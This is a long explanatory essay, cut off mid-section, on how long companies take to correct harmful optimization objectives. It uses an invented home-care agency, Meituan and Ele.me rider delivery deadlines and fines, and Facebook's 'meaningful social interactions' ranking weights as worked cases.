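# How long deployed optimizing systems take to correct a harmful objective

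## What counts as an objective, a harm and a correction

Many companies run part of their business with optimizing systems, which consist of software that pushes a measured quantity up or down and the rules and staff around it. A delivery app shortens delivery times, a social feed increases the time people spend on it, and a warehouse system raises the number of items a worker handles in an hour. A system's objective is whatever the software, rules and staff together are actually driven to achieve. In several documented cases, the objective hurt people, and the company then changed it, changed something closely related, or left it alone. The correction delay is the time from the first documented evidence of harm to a change that removes or reduces the pressure causing it. This delay now also matters for AI models, because developers train them against a score and learn of some harms only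 after release.

A delay is the time between two dates, but people who argue about a case often choose different dates. They may also disagree about what the objective was, whether it caused the harm, and whether the later change altered it.

### The loop and its objective

A thermostat is one of the simplest optimizing systems. It measures the temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. Commercial systems follow the same steps, but they measure a business figure instead of the temperature, and people do part of the work.

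An imaginary home-care agency sends carers to elderly patients. Its scheduling software records how long each visit took, compares that with a target of 30 minutes, and packs the next week's rounds more tightly wherever carers finished early. The agency also withholds a bonus from any carer who overruns more than five times in a month. That rule is in a staff handbook rather than the code, but it is still part of the loop, and probably the part that affects carers most. Recommender systems, which pick posts, videos or products for each user, also depend on people. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), a survey of these systems, notes that teams choose and evaluate the objectives, so how those teams work helps determine what users see.

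A promise of dignity in old age on the agency's website is poor evidence of the objective, even if its founders mean it. Safety researchers at the AI company DeepMind distinguish three specifications of a system, which Analytics India Magazine summarizes. The ideal specification is what the system's makers wish for, the design specification is the blueprint they actually build from, and the revealed specification is how the system behaves. The ideal and design specifications can differ for years without anybody lying. Finding the objective therefore requires looking at what the system counts, rewards and punishes.

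The social network X offers a rare chance to do this with real numbers. Its feed predicts how likely a user is to react to a post in various ways, multiplies each probability by a ranking weight (the number of points the formula gives to that reaction), and adds up the results. In August 2026 X published details of the formula, and Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, relayed the approximate weights: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for a follow, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link to share it. Suppose a sunset photograph has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while an insulting political claim has a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply. These probabilities are made up, but the arithmetic follows the weights:

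- sunset: 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.15
- insult: 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 5 = 0.27

The insult outranks the photographer's post with a fifth as many likes. Penalties can reverse the order if they are large enough. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that blocks, mutes and abuse reports carry negative weights. If 2% of readers would block the author of the insult and nobody would block the photographer, a block would have to subtract 6 points to make the two scores equal.

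Published formulas have limits as evidence. Researchers told Engadget that the code X released earlier in 2026 did not give outsiders the kind of transparency they could use (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, the Knight First Amendment Institute's analysis of an earlier release, warned that platforms adjust their weights frequently. A weight is therefore evidence about the objective on a particular date. Most companies never publish their weights, so the evidence about them has to come from sources such as leaked memos, court exhibits and workers' pay slips.

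### Proxy metrics and Goodhart's law

Minutes per visit is a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that the agency uses in place of efficient care, which it values but cannot easily measure. Feeds use engagement (clicks, likes, replies, viewing time) in place of whether people value what they see, but people can easily engage with things they don't value. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) gives the example of a user who replies to a post out of anger, or who keeps watching addictive videos out of temptation.

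Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes an attempt to measure this gap on X. Researchers surveyed 715 randomly selected users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism. They then scored posts against those values in two feeds, one from accounts the user followed and one the algorithm selected. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that fitted them. This is decent evidence that engagement is a bad proxy for what people say they care about, but it is not yet evidence of harm, because a feed can annoy people without harming them.

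The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as the collapse, under optimization, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. The paper describes four mechanisms, three of which matter for platforms and workplaces.

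Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form, and it affects every imperfect metric. If the agency promotes the ten fastest of its thousand carers, some of them will have been fast only because they had easy patients. Extremal Goodhart is more dangerous, because the proxy tracks the goal within the range people have observed but not beyond it. Cutting visits from 50 minutes to 40 may remove idle time, but cutting them from 25 to 15 removes the medication check because nothing else is left to cut. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when people respond to the metric in pursuit of their own aims. For example, carers mark a visit as finished while they are still upstairs, or publishers write angrier headlines because replies raise their scores. Manheim and Garrabrant call one form of it "cobra effects", after a story, perhaps a legend, that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed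 them.

A metric can be treated as the goal plus an error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimizing the metric depends on how common very large errors are. If they are rare compared with very large successes, optimizing the metric keeps helping the goal. If they are more common, further optimization becomes useless (the weak form of Goodhart's law) or harms the goal (the strong form). A company can therefore test a target under light pressure, find that the metric and the goal rise together, and still be wrong about what happens when the pressure grows.

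Goodhart's law does not cover every harmful objective, because Manheim and Garrabrant define it in terms of the goal the optimizer intends. If the home-care agency only wants more visits per day, short visits serve its goal and the proxy has not failed, even though patients are harmed. This difference affects how long a correction takes. A company has its own reason to fix a metric that has stopped serving its goal, but when the metric serves that goal while harming others, the reason has to come from outside.

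### What counts as harm

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows that official definitions of harm from AI vary widely. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) includes any event or series of events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, harm to health, or a breach of legal obligations that protect labor rights, among other things. The European Union's AI Act reserves the term "serious incident" for graver harms, such as death or serious harm to health. California's law SB 53 is narrower still and covers the most advanced models and events such as a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury.

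The OECD's wording suits optimizing systems best because it covers a series of events and indirect causes. The word "incident" still fits them awkwardly, because a bad objective typically puts a little extra pressure on many people every day, and there may be no single day on which the harm happened. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it is still unresolved when a single incident begins and ends, and how to count one whose harm is spread over many people. The workable way to time a correction is to start from the first documented evidence, which has a date, and accept that the harm started earlier.

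### Seven dates and the delays between them

Seven dates describe the history of a harmful objective. The table lists them for the home-care agency, with each event on the first day of the month.

| Date | What happens | The invented agency |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | The system goes live with the objective | January 2019 |
| First evidence of harm | Somebody documents harm and connects it with the system | July 2019: a district nurse counts missed doses among the agency's patients |
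| Knowledge inside the company | Staff have evidence of the harm | January 2020: an analyst at the agency traces the missed doses to short visits |
| Public exposure | Outsiders at large learn of it | March 2023: a newspaper prints the analyst's memo |
| First change | The company alters something in response | May 2023: carers may request ten extra minutes for a frail patient |
| Correction of the objective | The harmful pressure goes or shrinks substantially | July 2024: the agency drops the 30-minute target and the bonus rule |
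| Measured fall in harm | Data show fewer people hurt | January 2025: a new count finds half as many missed doses |

The detection delay runs from deployment to knowledge inside the company, here 12 months. The decision delay runs from that knowledge to the first change, 40 months, and the implementation delay from the first change to the correction, 14 months. These add up to the 66 months from deployment to correction. The disclosure delay, from inside knowledge to public exposure, is 38 months and overlaps the decision delay. Economists divide delays in government policy in much the same way, into the time taken to recognize a shock, the time taken to decide on a response, and the time before the economy reacts. The last of these corresponds to the six months between the agency's correction and the measured fall.

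The agency and a patient's daughter would give different answers for how long the correction took. The agency counts from the newspaper story to the first change, the extra ten minutes, and gets two months. The daughter counts from the nurse's figures to the end of the 30-minute target and gets five years. Of the 58 months between their answers, 44 come from the agency starting its count at the newspaper story, and 14 from stopping at the extra ten minutes. The daughter's answer is the correction delay. The agency's answer is also worth knowing, but it measures how fast the agency reacts to bad publicity.

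Real records show the same sensitivity. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) studied whether companies had warned investors about a type of AI risk before it did damage. Of its 9,001 incidents, 4,276 had a recorded start of harm. When the researchers instead dated those 4,276 by their entry in a database, 106 more counted as previously disclosed, because the companies had filed their warnings after the harm began but before the incident was entered.

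Each date has its own weakness. First evidence can lag far behind the harm, partly because automatic monitoring misses a lot, and harm that nobody documents has no date at all. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) examined 36 publicly documented failures of AI systems and found that no alert had fired in 19 of them; people discovered the problem through audits, manual reviews or complaints. The median time to detection was 2 hours for infrastructure faults and 720 hours, or 30 days, for faults in the evaluation itself. Those medians rest on four and five incidents, so they are rough, but the direction makes sense because a server crash sets off an alarm, while a harmful objective may show up on the company's dashboard as good results.

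Knowledge inside the company is even harder to date, because the proof is usually in private documents. Often a leaked memo shows only that staff knew by the date it was written. Disclosure has legal deadlines, but a company can meet them by reporting the incident without changing the objective. As Sidhu and colleagues set out, the EU's AI Act gives companies between 2 and 15 days to notify authorities of a serious incident, depending on the kind of harm, and SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

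### What a correction is, and what it is not

A correction changes the objective to remove or reduce the pressure causing the harm. It can be as simple as a new set of weights. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, used data on roughly 70 million shared links to calculate alternative ranking weights for Facebook. Weights chosen to give users more value also reduced misinformation, although that was not the aim of the calculation. The study used past data, not a live trial, but it suggests that changing a few coefficients can have a large effect.

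A useful test is whether the same conduct would be treated differently the day after the announcement. If a carer who stays 45 minutes with a confused patient would still lose the bonus, the agency has not made a correction, whatever else it has done.

A promise fails the test most clearly. Suppose the agency's director says in April 2023 that patients come first, but the next week's rounds are as tight as before. The record should list that date as the date of a speech, not of a correction. A new label is harder to spot. The agency might rename the 30-minute target a "guide time" while the software still plans to it and the bonus still depends on it. One then has to check whether carers are still penalised for missing the time, because the penalty made them hurry, not the word "target".

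Families may badly need compensation, but it doesn't count as a correction because the next patient still gets the same short visit. A large enough payout may persuade the agency that short visits cost more than they save. If the agency then makes a correction, its date is later than the payout's.

The extra ten minutes added in May 2023 are a partial correction because they reduce the pressure for some patients but leave the main target in place. A partial correction can also move the pressure elsewhere, for instance if the software makes up those ten minutes by shortening the next visit. A rollback, which restores an earlier version of a system, corrects the objective only to the extent that the earlier version lacked the harmful pressure.

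A correction usually has a trigger, an event without which it would probably not have come when it did. Identifying the trigger in a real case takes some argument. There are four candidates. Journalists can make the harm public, as the newspaper did with the analyst's memo. A regulator can order a change or threaten a fine. A lawsuit can end in damages or an injunction, and can force the company to make internal documents public along the way. Managers can also decide to act on the company's own data before anyone outside takes an interest. The public record depends on the trigger. A lawsuit produces dated exhibits about who knew what, while a company that quietly fixes its own target may leave no public sign that anything was ever wrong.

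## Partial and full correction of delivery deadlines in China

Meituan and Ele.me deliver most of China's takeaway meals, with a joint market share of almost 98% according to Sheehan and Du (2022) in *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations*. For years both companies gave riders less and less time per order and fined them for lateness. On 8 September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published an investigation that linked the deadlines to traffic accidents, and both companies made a concession the next day. The fines lasted much longer. The All-China Federation of Trade Unions, the official union body, announced on 26 November 2026 that the two companies had ended them, but the deadlines remain.

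### How one speed-up led to the next

When a customer orders lunch, Meituan's software looks for a nearby rider with a direct route, and usually gives that rider three to five orders together. Five orders mean ten stops, and because each pickup has to come before its drop-off, there are 10!/2⁵ = 113,400 possible sequences. The software chooses one, predicts how long each step will take and sets a deadline for every meal.

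The predictions were wrong for ordinary reasons. *Renwu* investigated for half a year and met about 30 riders. In the English translation by Chuang (2020), a collective that writes about China, riders describe soup that the restaurant hadn't started to cook, a 74-storey tower with one lift for deliveries, and navigation that sent scooters against the traffic, apparently because it used walking routes. A Meituan algorithm expert had written that food preparation times were very hard to predict. Riders who lost time to these problems usually had to make it up on the road.

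The penalty for late delivery depended on the type of rider. Station riders work fixed shifts for a local delivery station, usually under a contractor such as Quhuo. Caixin Global's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants' Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020) describes Quhuo as managing riders at arm's length from the platforms. Crowdsourced riders, who sign up through an app and choose their own orders, lost half the delivery fee in 2020 if they arrived one minute late. A Meituan rider in Hunan described a penalty based on his on-time rate: below 98% he lost 0.1 yuan on every order, and below 97% he lost 0.2. In a month of 1,000 orders, his 21st late delivery would cost him 100 yuan, and his 31st another 100. Late orders also reduced the pay of the station's managers, and stations in the bottom tenth of their region risked losing their place on the platform.

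Rules like these push riders to deliver early. If a rider's times for similar trips follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, he has to average about 10 minutes less than the limit to be on time for 98% of orders. Software that learns from completed trips then treats those 10 minutes as slack. *中国外卖行业研究报告* (2023), a study by the Hong Kong labour rights group China Labour Bulletin, reports that when riders found a shortcut, the system updated its routes and the time limit shrank. Many shortcuts were illegal. One rider in suburban Shanghai told *Renwu* that he rode against the traffic on almost every order and saved about five minutes each time. Neither company published its updating rule, so outsiders can't say how much of the shortening came from this loop and how much from managers' targets.

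A former Meituan station manager, whom *Renwu* calls Jin Zhuangzhuang, remembered the limit for a 3-kilometre delivery as 60 minutes in 2016, 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. The industry's average delivery time also fell by 10 minutes between 2016 and 2019. Around October 2019, a Meituan rider in Chongqing began to see a maximum of 30 minutes for deliveries of up to 3 kilometres. Customers got used to the shorter times. A man in Shanghai who used to watch a 45-minute TV episode while he waited became accustomed to 26 minutes, and he called the rider five times when one meal took more than 30. Restaurants chose between rival stations partly by how quickly each station's riders arrived.

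The companies had a business reason for these deadlines. In an article at the end of 2017, Meituan's engineers listed efficiency, experience and cost, but not safety, as what the platform optimised. They reported that four riders could now do the work of five.

### What the accident figures can bear

*Renwu* collected police figures from several cities. In Shanghai, traffic accidents killed or injured a delivery rider roughly every two days in the first half of 2017. In Chengdu, police counted 196 accidents and 155 casualties in 2018. Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who had interviewed riders for years, told the magazine that shrinking time limits were the most important cause.

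The figures alone don't prove this. Sina Online's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020) reports 117 accidents involving parcel couriers and food riders in Shanghai in 2017, which killed 9 people and injured 134. For the first half of 2019, China Labour Bulletin reports 325 accidents, with 5 dead and 324 injured. At that pace, accidents had risen more than fivefold in two years, while deaths had risen only from 9 a year to 10. A real fivefold rise in crashes should have killed more people, so part of the increase is probably better recording of minor accidents. The counts also include parcel couriers (Meituan and Ele.me accounted for 220 of the 325), and they don't measure accidents per order.

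Accounts from riders and police are better evidence of why riders broke traffic rules. Riders said they ran red lights to avoid fines, and the police who stopped them came to the same view. Wang Haisu, a Shanghai traffic officer, told City News Service that the algorithm's effect on delivery times and pay led riders to run red lights and ride against traffic.

In April 2018, well before the article, the head of Meituan's delivery management team told the technology site 36Kr that the company worried about road accidents. Its remedies did not change the deadlines. It developed a voice-controlled headset, but none of the riders *Renwu* interviewed had received one. It also showed safety videos in the app at random moments, and a rider who stopped at the roadside to watch one was hit by a bicycle and sprained an ankle.

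### Eight minutes, then a formula

On 9 September 2020 Meituan promised riders eight minutes of "flexible time", with longer limits in bad weather. For the Chongqing rider who had 30 minutes to travel 3 kilometres, eight more would have restored the 2018 limit. The change was a real relief, but the system could still learn from riders' delivery times. If riders kept delivering early to be safe, it could shorten the limits again and cancel out the extra eight minutes.

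Ele.me added a button that let customers agree to wait five or ten minutes longer, and said it would excuse the occasional late order from riders with good records. Critics objected that the button passed the problem to customers. They had a point, because the rider's deadline stayed the same unless the customer pressed it. Both concessions were partial corrections, and Ele.me's also shifted some of the pressure to customers.

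The next changes followed government action. In July 2021 seven government bodies told platforms not to use the "strictest algorithm" for assessing riders and to adopt a "moderate algorithm" with looser time limits. The guidance had no legal force, as China Labour Bulletin points out, but Meituan's shares lost more than 28% in two days. That September the company explained how it set deadlines. According to Caixin Global's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021), it calculated four estimates and used the longest:

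deadline = max(model, city, segment, distance)

The model estimate came from machine learning on order details, demand and supply. The other three, which Meituan called protection times, were based on local conditions such as traffic, the usual duration of each step, and the distance. Suppose the model estimate is 29 minutes and the other three are 31, 33 and 30. The rider gets the longest, 33 minutes. If riders then speed up, the usual duration of the steps may drop to 30 minutes and the model's estimate to 26. The deadline then falls to 31 minutes, the estimate based on local conditions. The formula therefore protects riders only to the extent that at least one estimate does not depend on how fast they ride, and Meituan did not publish enough for outsiders to check that. The formula also did not address the unsafe routes. *Battle the algorithms* (Seow and Zhang, 2021) reported that, two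 months later, a rider named Zhuang described speeding through red lights and riding on the wrong side of the road to avoid losing half his earnings.

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in 2022, turned part of this into regulation. Most of the text concerns news and social feeds, but one provision covers software that dispatches workers and requires platforms to protect the workers' pay and rest. The provision is vaguely worded, and its practical effect came through a public registry in which Meituan and Ele.me had to describe their algorithms. Meituan registered its rule of using the longest of four time estimates, and Ele.me stated that it would not use the minimum delivery time. An employee of one of the two companies told Sheehan and Du that adjusting the delivery algorithms had become a top engineering priority.

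Fixed minimum times came more slowly, and no national or local law sets a specific delivery time. Shanghai's market regulator described the existing rules in a reply to a city legislator, 上海市市场监督管理局's *对市十六届人大四次会议第0958号代表建议的答复* (2026). A code that an industry association issued in 2023 requires at least 30 minutes for deliveries within 3 kilometres. That is generous for a 500-metre trip, but for the full 3 kilometres it is 8 minutes less than the 2018 limit. Under a voluntary national standard of December 2025, platforms should assume an average speed of no more than 15 km/h, at which 3 kilometres take 12 minutes of riding.

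A campaign against harmful algorithms, which the national internet regulator and three other agencies began in late 2024, addressed the feedback loop in which fast deliveries shorten later deadlines. An earlier reply from the Shanghai regulator, 上海市市场监督管理局's *对市十六届人大三次会议第0115号代表建议的答复* (2025), addressed public concern that traffic violations kept shortening the estimated times. It reported that platforms had removed orders with implausibly short times and orders that involved violations from the data used for those estimates. On paper this is the most important change of the period, because a rider who jumps a red light no longer shortens the next rider's deadline. However, it depends on the platform detecting the violation, and fast trips by riders who hurry without breaking traffic rules remain in the data.

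### Two groups of riders and several end dates

Meituan began replacing fines for late deliveries with points for its station riders, and later for its crowdsourced riders. 赵 (2026), in *骑手超时罚款退场！18家平台完成算法协商*, an article in the newspaper *National Business Daily*, distinguishes the two groups and dates the first trials for station riders to 2022. TechNode's *Meituan addresses rider conditions with pledge to end delivery time penalties* (2024) reported in December 2024 that points had replaced fines in 80 cities for what it calls Meituan Express riders, who appear to be the station riders. Eight months later, according to Sixth Tone's *Never Too Late* (2025), the points system had reached 22 cities, but this figure covers only the trial for crowdsourced riders, which began in the city of Quanzhou.

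Other reports describe the second programme at different stages. Guo and Wang (2025), in *Food delivery platforms to do away with financial penalties, sparking debate*, counted more than 30 cities in October 2025, and City News Service later counted more than 70. 陆 and 陈 (2026), in *抽成降了、超时免罚了、判责有人管了*, describe a separate programme at Ele.me, which now operates as Taobao Flash Sale. The end date is also uncertain. 云飞 (2026), in *美团推进算法治理优化*, relays a statement that Meituan's scheme covered the whole country in 2025.

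| Date | Riders | Where points had replaced fines | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Meituan, station | First trials | 赵 |
| December 2024 | Meituan, station | 80 cities | TechNode |
| December 2024 | Meituan, crowdsourced | Quanzhou | 赵 |
| August 2025 | Meituan, crowdsourced | 22 cities | Sixth Tone |
| October 2025 | Meituan, apparently crowdsourced | More than 30 cities | Guo and Wang |
| After mid-October 2025 | Meituan, apparently crowdsourced | More than 70 cities | City News Service |
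| November 2025 | Taobao Flash Sale | 60 cities | 陆 and 陈 |
| During 2025 | Meituan | Whole country | 云飞 |
| By November 2026 | Both companies | Whole country | 赵 |

The gap between the last two rows may only be the time between a rollout and its announcement. But Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026) reports that China's internet regulator was still describing late penalties as "reduced or removed" in September 2026, so the end of 2025 is best read as the date for Meituan only.

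The contractors that run delivery stations can also impose their own penalties on station riders. During a 2023 strike in the city of Shanwei, Meituan station riders complained of losing 50 yuan for each day they failed to log on. The union federation plans to extend the 2026 agreements to the platforms' branches and labour contractors, which suggests that the first round did not fully bind them.

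### Whether points are a correction or a new label

A correction counts if the companies now treat the same conduct differently. Before the change, a crowdsourced rider who arrived a minute late lost half the fee. Under Meituan's new scheme, which works like penalty points on a driving licence, the rider loses points instead of money. Riders whose scores fall too low after repeated lateness must take training or stop receiving orders for a while. At Taobao Flash Sale, crowdsourced riders start with 70 points, lose at most 2 for a late order and earn a bonus above 75. A rider on 70 who is late once loses no money directly, but a rider on 76 can drop to 74 and lose the bonus.

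The change therefore makes a real difference for riders who are occasionally late. The benefit is less clear for those who are often late, because they can lose more money in a week without orders than in a week of fines. Riders disagree about the change. Li Yingke, who delivers for Meituan, told Guo and Wang that riders wouldn't have to rush as much. Zhao Xuena, also with Meituan, worried about her wages, because the system doesn't prioritise riders with low service scores when it assigns orders.

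The Shanghai regulator gives a different account in a third reply, 上海市市场监督管理局's *对市十六届人大四次会议第1220号代表建议的答复* (2026). It says Meituan keeps four scores for each rider, and that the safety score, which covers traffic violations, accidents and service performance, affects orders the most. If so, riders now get fewer orders if they ride dangerously, which reverses the old pressure on them to do so. Meituan also pays riders for stopping at lights. In 2025 it spent 70 million yuan on nearly 1.28 million of these rewards, or about 55 yuan each.

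A safety score can discourage injured riders from claiming insurance. The legislator who prompted the regulator's reply had objected that platforms count insurance claims in a rider's rating and tie the number of orders to that rating. If riders withheld claims to protect their ratings, that would be another case of adversarial Goodhart, and it would distort the data that could show whether riding had become safer.

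The more basic pressure is piecework. An Ele.me rider in Shanghai estimated for *Renwu* that obeying every traffic law would halve the number of orders he could deliver in a day. Because platforms pay by the order, his pay would also fall by about half, even if he were never fined. Replacing fines with points is therefore a substantial but partial correction, since it removes the sharpest penalty but keeps the deadline and the reward for speed.

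### Red lights and bargaining in 2026

On 31 July 2026 Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale began a trial in Suzhou that adds the time riders wait at red lights to their delivery deadlines. Meituan followed in parts of Beijing on 13 August. Sixth Tone's *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights* (2026) explains that the app measures each wait by combining live data from traffic lights with the rider's position, direction and route.

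Meituan had previously estimated waiting times from past data and built them into the limit. If the old system allowed 60 seconds for a junction, a rider who ran the light saved that time for the rest of the delivery. The new system extends the deadline only by the time a rider actually waits, so running a light no longer helps the rider meet it. Waiting still makes each delivery take longer, however, which reduces the number of orders a rider can complete in a day. Meituan expected the system to cover more than a million riders by the end of 2026.

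Platforms were bargaining over the rules in the same months. In March 2026 the union federation, the labour ministry and two business federations issued guidelines on who should negotiate platforms' work rules and algorithms, and how. The union federation held 68 meetings to collect complaints, some at union rest stations and parcel depots. By 10 November, 18 platforms in delivery, parcels, road freight and ride-hailing had signed agreements covering more than 25 million workers. On 26 November the federation presented the end of late fines at Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale as one of the results.

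王 (2026), in *当平台算法学会"商量"，奔跑者才更有尊严*, a commentary in *National Business Daily*, welcomed the agreements but warned that signing them does not guarantee they will be implemented. Riders will see any effect in the pay, orders and appeal decisions shown in the app. 王 also lists injury protection and long working hours as unresolved issues, and notes that China has more than 84 million workers in new forms of employment, over three times as many as the agreements cover.

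### What the pilot results leave out

When fines for late delivery ended in some pilot cities, the late rate rose by about 0.8% and the complaint rate fell by 12%, according to *算法治理落地！美团、淘宝闪购全面取消超时扣款* (2026), an article from the Ningbo news service 甬派. These are the most widely useful figures on the end of fines, but also the hardest to check. The article draws on four other news outlets and introduces the numbers with "data show", without naming who collected them, in which cities or over what period. It is also unclear whether the 0.8% rise is relative or in percentage points. If 3% of orders were late before, a rise of 0.8 percentage points would bring the rate to 3.8%, or about a quarter more late orders, while a relative rise of 0.8% would bring it to 3.02%, a change too small to notice.

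Meituan's own account is even vaguer. The company told Zhao that users' experience and riders' interests had remained steady overall during the trials. The companies' main worry was that riders would dawdle without fines. If the pilot figures are right, riders did not, but the figures don't show whether fewer riders got hurt, which was the reason for the change.

City News Service reports that violations and accidents involving riders fell in Shanghai after a new algorithm was introduced, but gives no numbers. Xinhua reports that 34.59 million workers had enrolled in an occupational injury scheme by the end of July 2026, but that figure doesn't measure how many needed the cover.

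The missing data are deaths and injuries per million orders, separately for station and crowdsourced riders, before and after each city's switch from fines to points. Meituan switched city by city, so the 22 cities that had points in August 2025, for example, could be compared with similar cities that still had fines. The injury scheme could supply many of the numbers, since it covers injuries that happen while a worker is carrying out a platform order. The last of the seven dates, that of the measured fall in harm, will stay blank until someone publishes such a comparison.

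### How long it took, and why

The Shanghai police figures for the first half of 2017 are a reasonable choice for the first documented evidence of harm. The table gives times from the end of that period, 30 June 2017, and also from the *Renwu* article.

| Event | From the police figures | From the *Renwu* article |
|---|---|---|
| First concessions, 9 September 2020 | 38 months | 1 day |
| Points for Meituan station riders in 80 cities, December 2024 | 90 months | 52 months |
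| Points nationwide by Meituan's account, end of 2025 | 102 months | 64 months |
| Union announcement, 26 November 2026 | 113 months | 75 months |

Press coverage triggered the first concession. Police had published accident figures, riders had gone on strike, and delivery work had trended online as one of the most dangerous jobs, but the deadlines had not changed. Both companies then made concessions overnight in response to one article. The political climate also helped. Sheehan and Du argue that censors might have found the article too inflammatory a few years earlier, when the government was championing its technology companies. By late 2020 the government was turning against them, and it later fined Meituan about $530 million for breaking competition law.

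China Labour Bulletin recorded 10 strikes by food delivery riders in 2017 and at least 45 in 2019, but the strikes achieved little directly. In May 2018 crowdsourced riders in Chongqing stopped work after Meituan cut the time for a 3-kilometre order from 40 minutes to 36 and introduced fines for refusing orders. Meituan usually blacklisted strikers, and the time limits kept falling. Chen Guojiang, who ran a mutual aid group for riders in Beijing, got Ele.me to apologise for a misleading bonus scheme and promise compensation in February 2021, but the police detained him the same month. During the Shanwei strike Meituan brought in riders from elsewhere at 10 yuan an order, when local riders were getting as little as 3.8 yuan. The strikes may still have helped indirectly by giving journalists evidence and worrying officials.

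Pressure from regulators is the most likely reason the fines ended. Meituan published its formula within two months of the 2021 guidance and cited that guidance when it did. In December 2024, within weeks of the start of the campaign on algorithms, it pledged to end fines for all riders and began the first trial with crowdsourced riders. The timing is suggestive but not conclusive, because Meituan had been testing an alternative to fines on station riders since 2022 and might have extended it anyway.

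The union probably played a limited part in ending Meituan's fines, since the company had set the end of 2025 as its deadline for abolishing them more than a year before the federation issued its guidelines. The evidence of union influence is somewhat stronger at Ele.me, where riders' representatives and the company signed an agreement to phase out late fines in September 2025. 王 describes an industry in which the first company to soften its rules lost out to its rivals. Bargaining can produce an agreement that binds all the large platforms, so that none can use this competition as an excuse for keeping strict rules. Yan Tian, a law professor at Peking University, told 陆 and 陈 that industry-wide unions had also solved the problem of organising riders who constantly change platforms. Whether the agreements hold will depend on enforcement, which has barely begun.

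That leaves JD.com, an e-commerce company that entered food delivery in 2025 and offered full social insurance to its full-time riders, who numbered 150,000 by October. It gave riders an alternative and probably made its rivals more eager to look generous. But Meituan made its pledge before JD.com entered the market, and JD.com did not announce its own trial of points, in 25 cities, until October 2025. Competition for customers had also helped to shorten the deadlines, and a third large company competing on speed could shorten them again.

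## Internal warnings and the slow change of Facebook's ranking weights

Unlike Meituan and Ele.me, where the pressure came mostly from outside, Facebook was criticised by its own employees, who got some of its ranking weights changed before the public knew what they were. In January 2018 Facebook rebuilt its News Feed, the stream of posts users see when they open the site, around a score called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), which counted an "angry" emoji as five likes. Facebook lowered that value in steps and reached zero around 1 October 2020, almost a year before the company's internal documents leaked. It made a more far-reaching change, to how the feed rewarded reshared posts, only for civic and health topics and in a few countries, because chief executive Mark Zuckerberg did not want to lose interactions.

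The dates come largely from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a product manager who left Facebook in May 2021, gave to the US Congress and the financial regulator. The Wall Street Journal reported on them that September in its Facebook Files series, which included Hagey and Horwitz's article on the ranking change, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. A month later, 17 news organisations had redacted copies, and Metz explained the ranking arithmetic for CNN in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*.

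### A score built in just over a month

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook fell through 2017, and the company feared that people would eventually stop using it. One data scientist wrote in 2020 that its teams "never really figured out why metrics declined". Zuckerberg gave a different reason for the new score in public, saying that research suggested passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with friends and family. Facebook would therefore encourage contact with friends even if people spent less time on the site. Both motives were probably real. One employee combined them in a training video, saying that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

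The News Feed team adopted the new goal in November 2017 and had a first version of the score by 21 December. To set the points, it surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. It also studied experiments that gave some people's posts a few extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts those people would write. The points therefore partly measured what kept people posting rather than what they found meaningful. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, noted that the team's account mentioned no survey questions about the content of the posts or comments.

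Hagey and Horwitz and Metz agree on most of the resulting points but not on event invitations.

| Action | Points in the first half of 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad", "angry") | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 in Metz; Hagey and Horwitz give 5 for a reply to an invite and 30 for an RSVP |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

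A comment was significant if it had at least five tokens, which are roughly words. Facebook then adjusted the total for how close the two people were, multiplying it by 0.5 if they only shared a group and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

Suppose a wedding photograph gets 60 likes, 4 "love" reactions and one significant comment, while an argument about immigration gets 6 likes, 8 "angry" reactions, 4 plain reshares and 12 significant comments:

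- photograph: 60 + 4 × 5 + 30 = 110
- argument: 6 + 8 × 5 + 4 × 5 + 12 × 30 = 426

The argument scores much higher than the photograph with fewer than half as many interactions. A five-word comment earns 30 points whether it is an insult or a congratulation. Even if everyone in the argument is a stranger to its author, and the photograph's admirers are friends whose interactions count in full, the argument still scores 426 × 0.3, or about 128.

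### Points for what happens further down the chain

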